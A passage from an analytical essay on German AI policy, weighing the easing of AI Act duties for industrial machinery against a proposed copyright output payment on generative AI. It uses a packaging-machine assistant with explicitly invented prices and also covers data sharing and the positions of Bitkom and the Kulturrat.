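The ordinary assistant in the first row gains nothing, because the heavy duties never applied to it. Its maker must still make sure the generated text is marked as artificial. If the control code is used in a safety function, the company has to check that function under machinery law, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

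In the second row, the deal removes the Act's technical requirements, which should return through machinery law by August 2028. The factory's duty to have a trained person oversee the system also falls away, and it may not return. A careful engineer would be unlikely to let a chatbot decide when to stop a packaging machine. She would use a small, separate vision model for that and leave the language model to answer questions. The company would then have two AI systems, and the deal would ease the rules only for the vision system, which generates no content.

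The output payment concerns the assistant. The following figures are invented. The company charges €1,000 per machine per year for the assistant and spends €200 of this on the American model. The payment is 5 per cent of revenue, and every company passes on the full cost and keeps the same profit in euros.

| Who owes the payment | Yearly price of the assistant |
|---|---:|
| Nobody, because technical text and code do not count | €1,000 |
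| Only the model provider | €1,011 |
| The model provider and the manufacturer, each on its full revenue | €1,064 |
| Both, but the manufacturer deducts what its supplier has paid | €1,053 |

If only the model provider pays, it has to raise its price from €200 to about €210.50 to keep the same income. An extra €10.50 a year is too little to affect whether anyone buys a packaging machine. The increase is larger if the manufacturer owes the payment too, because the charge then also applies to what it earns from its own engineering. Deducting the supplier's payment removes only a small part of that charge.

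Under the reported terms, providers of generative AI services would have to pay. A machine builder that sells a text-writing assistant under its own name could easily count as one. Lawmakers could prevent this by charging only the company that supplies the underlying model, or by exempting tools that customers use only to run a machine.

It is also uncertain whether the assistant's output competes with human work. An explanation of a fault code might replace a technical writer's page, but a note telling the next shift to check a belt doesn't replace anything that someone would have sold. The treatment of code affects both the assistant and the company's own programmers. Cornelißen thinks the cost to software teams depends on it.

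Even a generous exemption might not keep the model's price down. The American provider sells the same model to the packaging company and to an advertising agency, and may not know exactly how either uses it. Unless customers declare their use, the provider may find it easiest to raise the price for everyone in Europe.

The manufacturer might also get a little money back as a rightholder, because its manuals are protected texts, if it has put them online without an opt-out. But if lawmakers count technical text when they set payments for manuals, they will probably also count it when they set charges for an assistant that explains a fault.

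None of this would happen quickly. According to the Kulturrat, platforms have so far paid nothing under an earlier payment right, which Germany created for authors when it implemented the 2019 directive's rules on upload platforms. Many cases are still pending before the arbitration board at the German patent office and before the courts. Similar disputes could delay an output payment, although a cautious AI provider might raise its prices early to build up a reserve.

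### Dearer models for the industry Berlin wants to help

The example suggests that a moderate payment would be only a nuisance for manufacturers. But Berlin's other proposals would add to their AI costs, through Wildberger's tax on AI revenue and the expense of proving that a model complies with EU copyright law. Each cost may be small on its own, but a company that uses AI to write most of its software would notice the total.

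Going without a new model would hurt the packaging company more than paying more for it. If an American provider delayed its newest model in Europe because it could not show how it had treated European opt-outs, the company would have to work with an older one. A Chinese competitor could use the new model in its design office and still sell its machines in Europe. An exemption from safety rules would not make up for that disadvantage. The duty to prove compliance therefore conflicts with Germany's industrial policy more seriously than the payment does, although the payment has received more attention.

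The government could ease the conflict by limiting the payment to songs, stories, images, films and journalism, and the duty of proof to future models. Programmers would then receive no payment, and authors could not rely on the duty of proof for books already in today's models. The government would have to choose whom to disappoint, but it can put that off with a general statement in favour of both industry and creators.

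### Sharing industrial data and controlling creative works

The German government wants companies to share more data. In the coalition agreement, the parties promised a culture of using and sharing data and of raising "data treasures". At the launch of the government's Hightech Agenda, Merz wanted people to talk less about data protection and more about using data, according to heise online's *Hightech Agenda*. At the Digital Summit, Leisegang writes, government and business representatives wanted to break open "data silos". But the government also wants creators to be able to opt out of AI training more easily and to check whether companies have complied.

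The two aims are easier to combine than they sound. A packaging machine produces temperature and vibration readings as a by-product, and its owner can often share them without losing sales, whereas a songwriter's income depends on the song. The parties also combined data sharing with "data sovereignty", which usually means that whoever holds the data keeps control of it. They envisaged a legal right to open data only from state institutions, and only where possible. A manufacturer asked to pool its maintenance records can therefore still refuse or ask for payment.

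If AI companies owe songwriters money for profiting from their songs, a machine builder with twenty years of repair records may ask why it should give those records away. Many of them have no copyright protection, so the output payment would not cover them. The machine builder would have to rely on contracts and on keeping the data secret, a practice that Berlin wants to end.

The conflict is sharper for personal data. Suppose a woman writes a blog about her family. The output payment could bring her a few euros. If the EU loosened data protection as the German government wants, AI companies could more easily train on what the blog reveals about her relatives, who would get no payment. It is hard to find a principle that supports both making AI companies pay for her writing and treating her relatives' privacy as an obstacle that the law should reduce.

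### Simpler rules beside new duties

Merz also said at the launch of the Hightech Agenda that Germany must cut back its bureaucratic jungle. The copyright plans would add some bureaucracy, since providers would have to document their training and somebody would have to work out which revenue and which rightholders count.

The government can argue that one invoice from a collecting society is less work than thousands of separate licences or lawsuits. This holds for licensing costs, but a provider that could have trained lawfully for free under the mining exception gets a new bill without any simplification.

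In the spring, Wildberger objected to double requirements for industries, such as machinery, that already had their own rules. By the same reasoning, Germany has little reason to make providers of general-purpose models document the same crawl twice. The AI Act already requires them to have a copyright policy and a training summary. If EU copyright law adds a duty to prove compliance, a single file, checked by a single authority, ought to satisfy both laws.

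The Commission told Germany that it must base the size of the streaming bill's investment duty on sufficient evidence and market data, and that a few market studies were not enough. The output payment is a proposal for EU law, so the legal test will be different, but it also needs evidence. Before anyone can defend a rate of 1, 5 or 10 per cent, the government needs an estimate of how much income authors lose to AI.

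### Bitkom, the Kulturrat and the critics

Most of the organisations involved support only one of the two policies. Bitkom, the digital association, supports lighter rules for industry. At the end of November, Bitkom (2026) welcomed the EU's draft strategy for AI in industry and called for concrete steps to implement it. It also opposes AI levies, so its position is more consistent than the government's. But it represents companies that sell AI as well as companies that use it, so it does not have to decide whether Suno should pay GEMA's members.

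Bitkom and the internet industry association eco both defend the existing copyright rules. Neither has a convincing answer for a composer who loses commissions to an AI generator that was lawfully trained on her songs without payment.

The Kulturrat supports the copyright side and would go further. It wants the EU to examine whether AI providers could be required to sign licence agreements on appropriate terms, as German law already requires of upload platforms. It also wants protection, outside copyright law, against AI imitations of performers' voices and personal features. It puts licences first and asks only that the output payment be examined, perhaps because its members include publishers and other exploiters of works as well as authors. A large publisher can negotiate a licence and would gain less from a flat sum.

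The critics of deregulation start from different concerns. Edinger, writing in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, presents Merz's promise in Hanover as a favour to capital, meant to make him popular with the industry. That is a fair description of the audience, but it does little to show whether the AI Act and machinery law really overlapped. Leisegang makes a more substantial objection, arguing that the Digital Summit treated work, education, consumer protection and the environment as side issues.

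He also notes that civil society was largely absent from the summit and thinks the government did not want it there. The parties had promised in the coalition agreement to involve civil society and trade unions appropriately, in the same passage where they promised to reduce the burdens of the AI Act. The omission matters for both policies. The BDI represents manufacturers and GEMA represents songwriters, and each got at least part of what it asked for. The operator of the packaging machine may lose her right under the AI Act to be told that a high-risk system is monitoring her work, and no collecting society will pay her if AI learns from the way she does her job.
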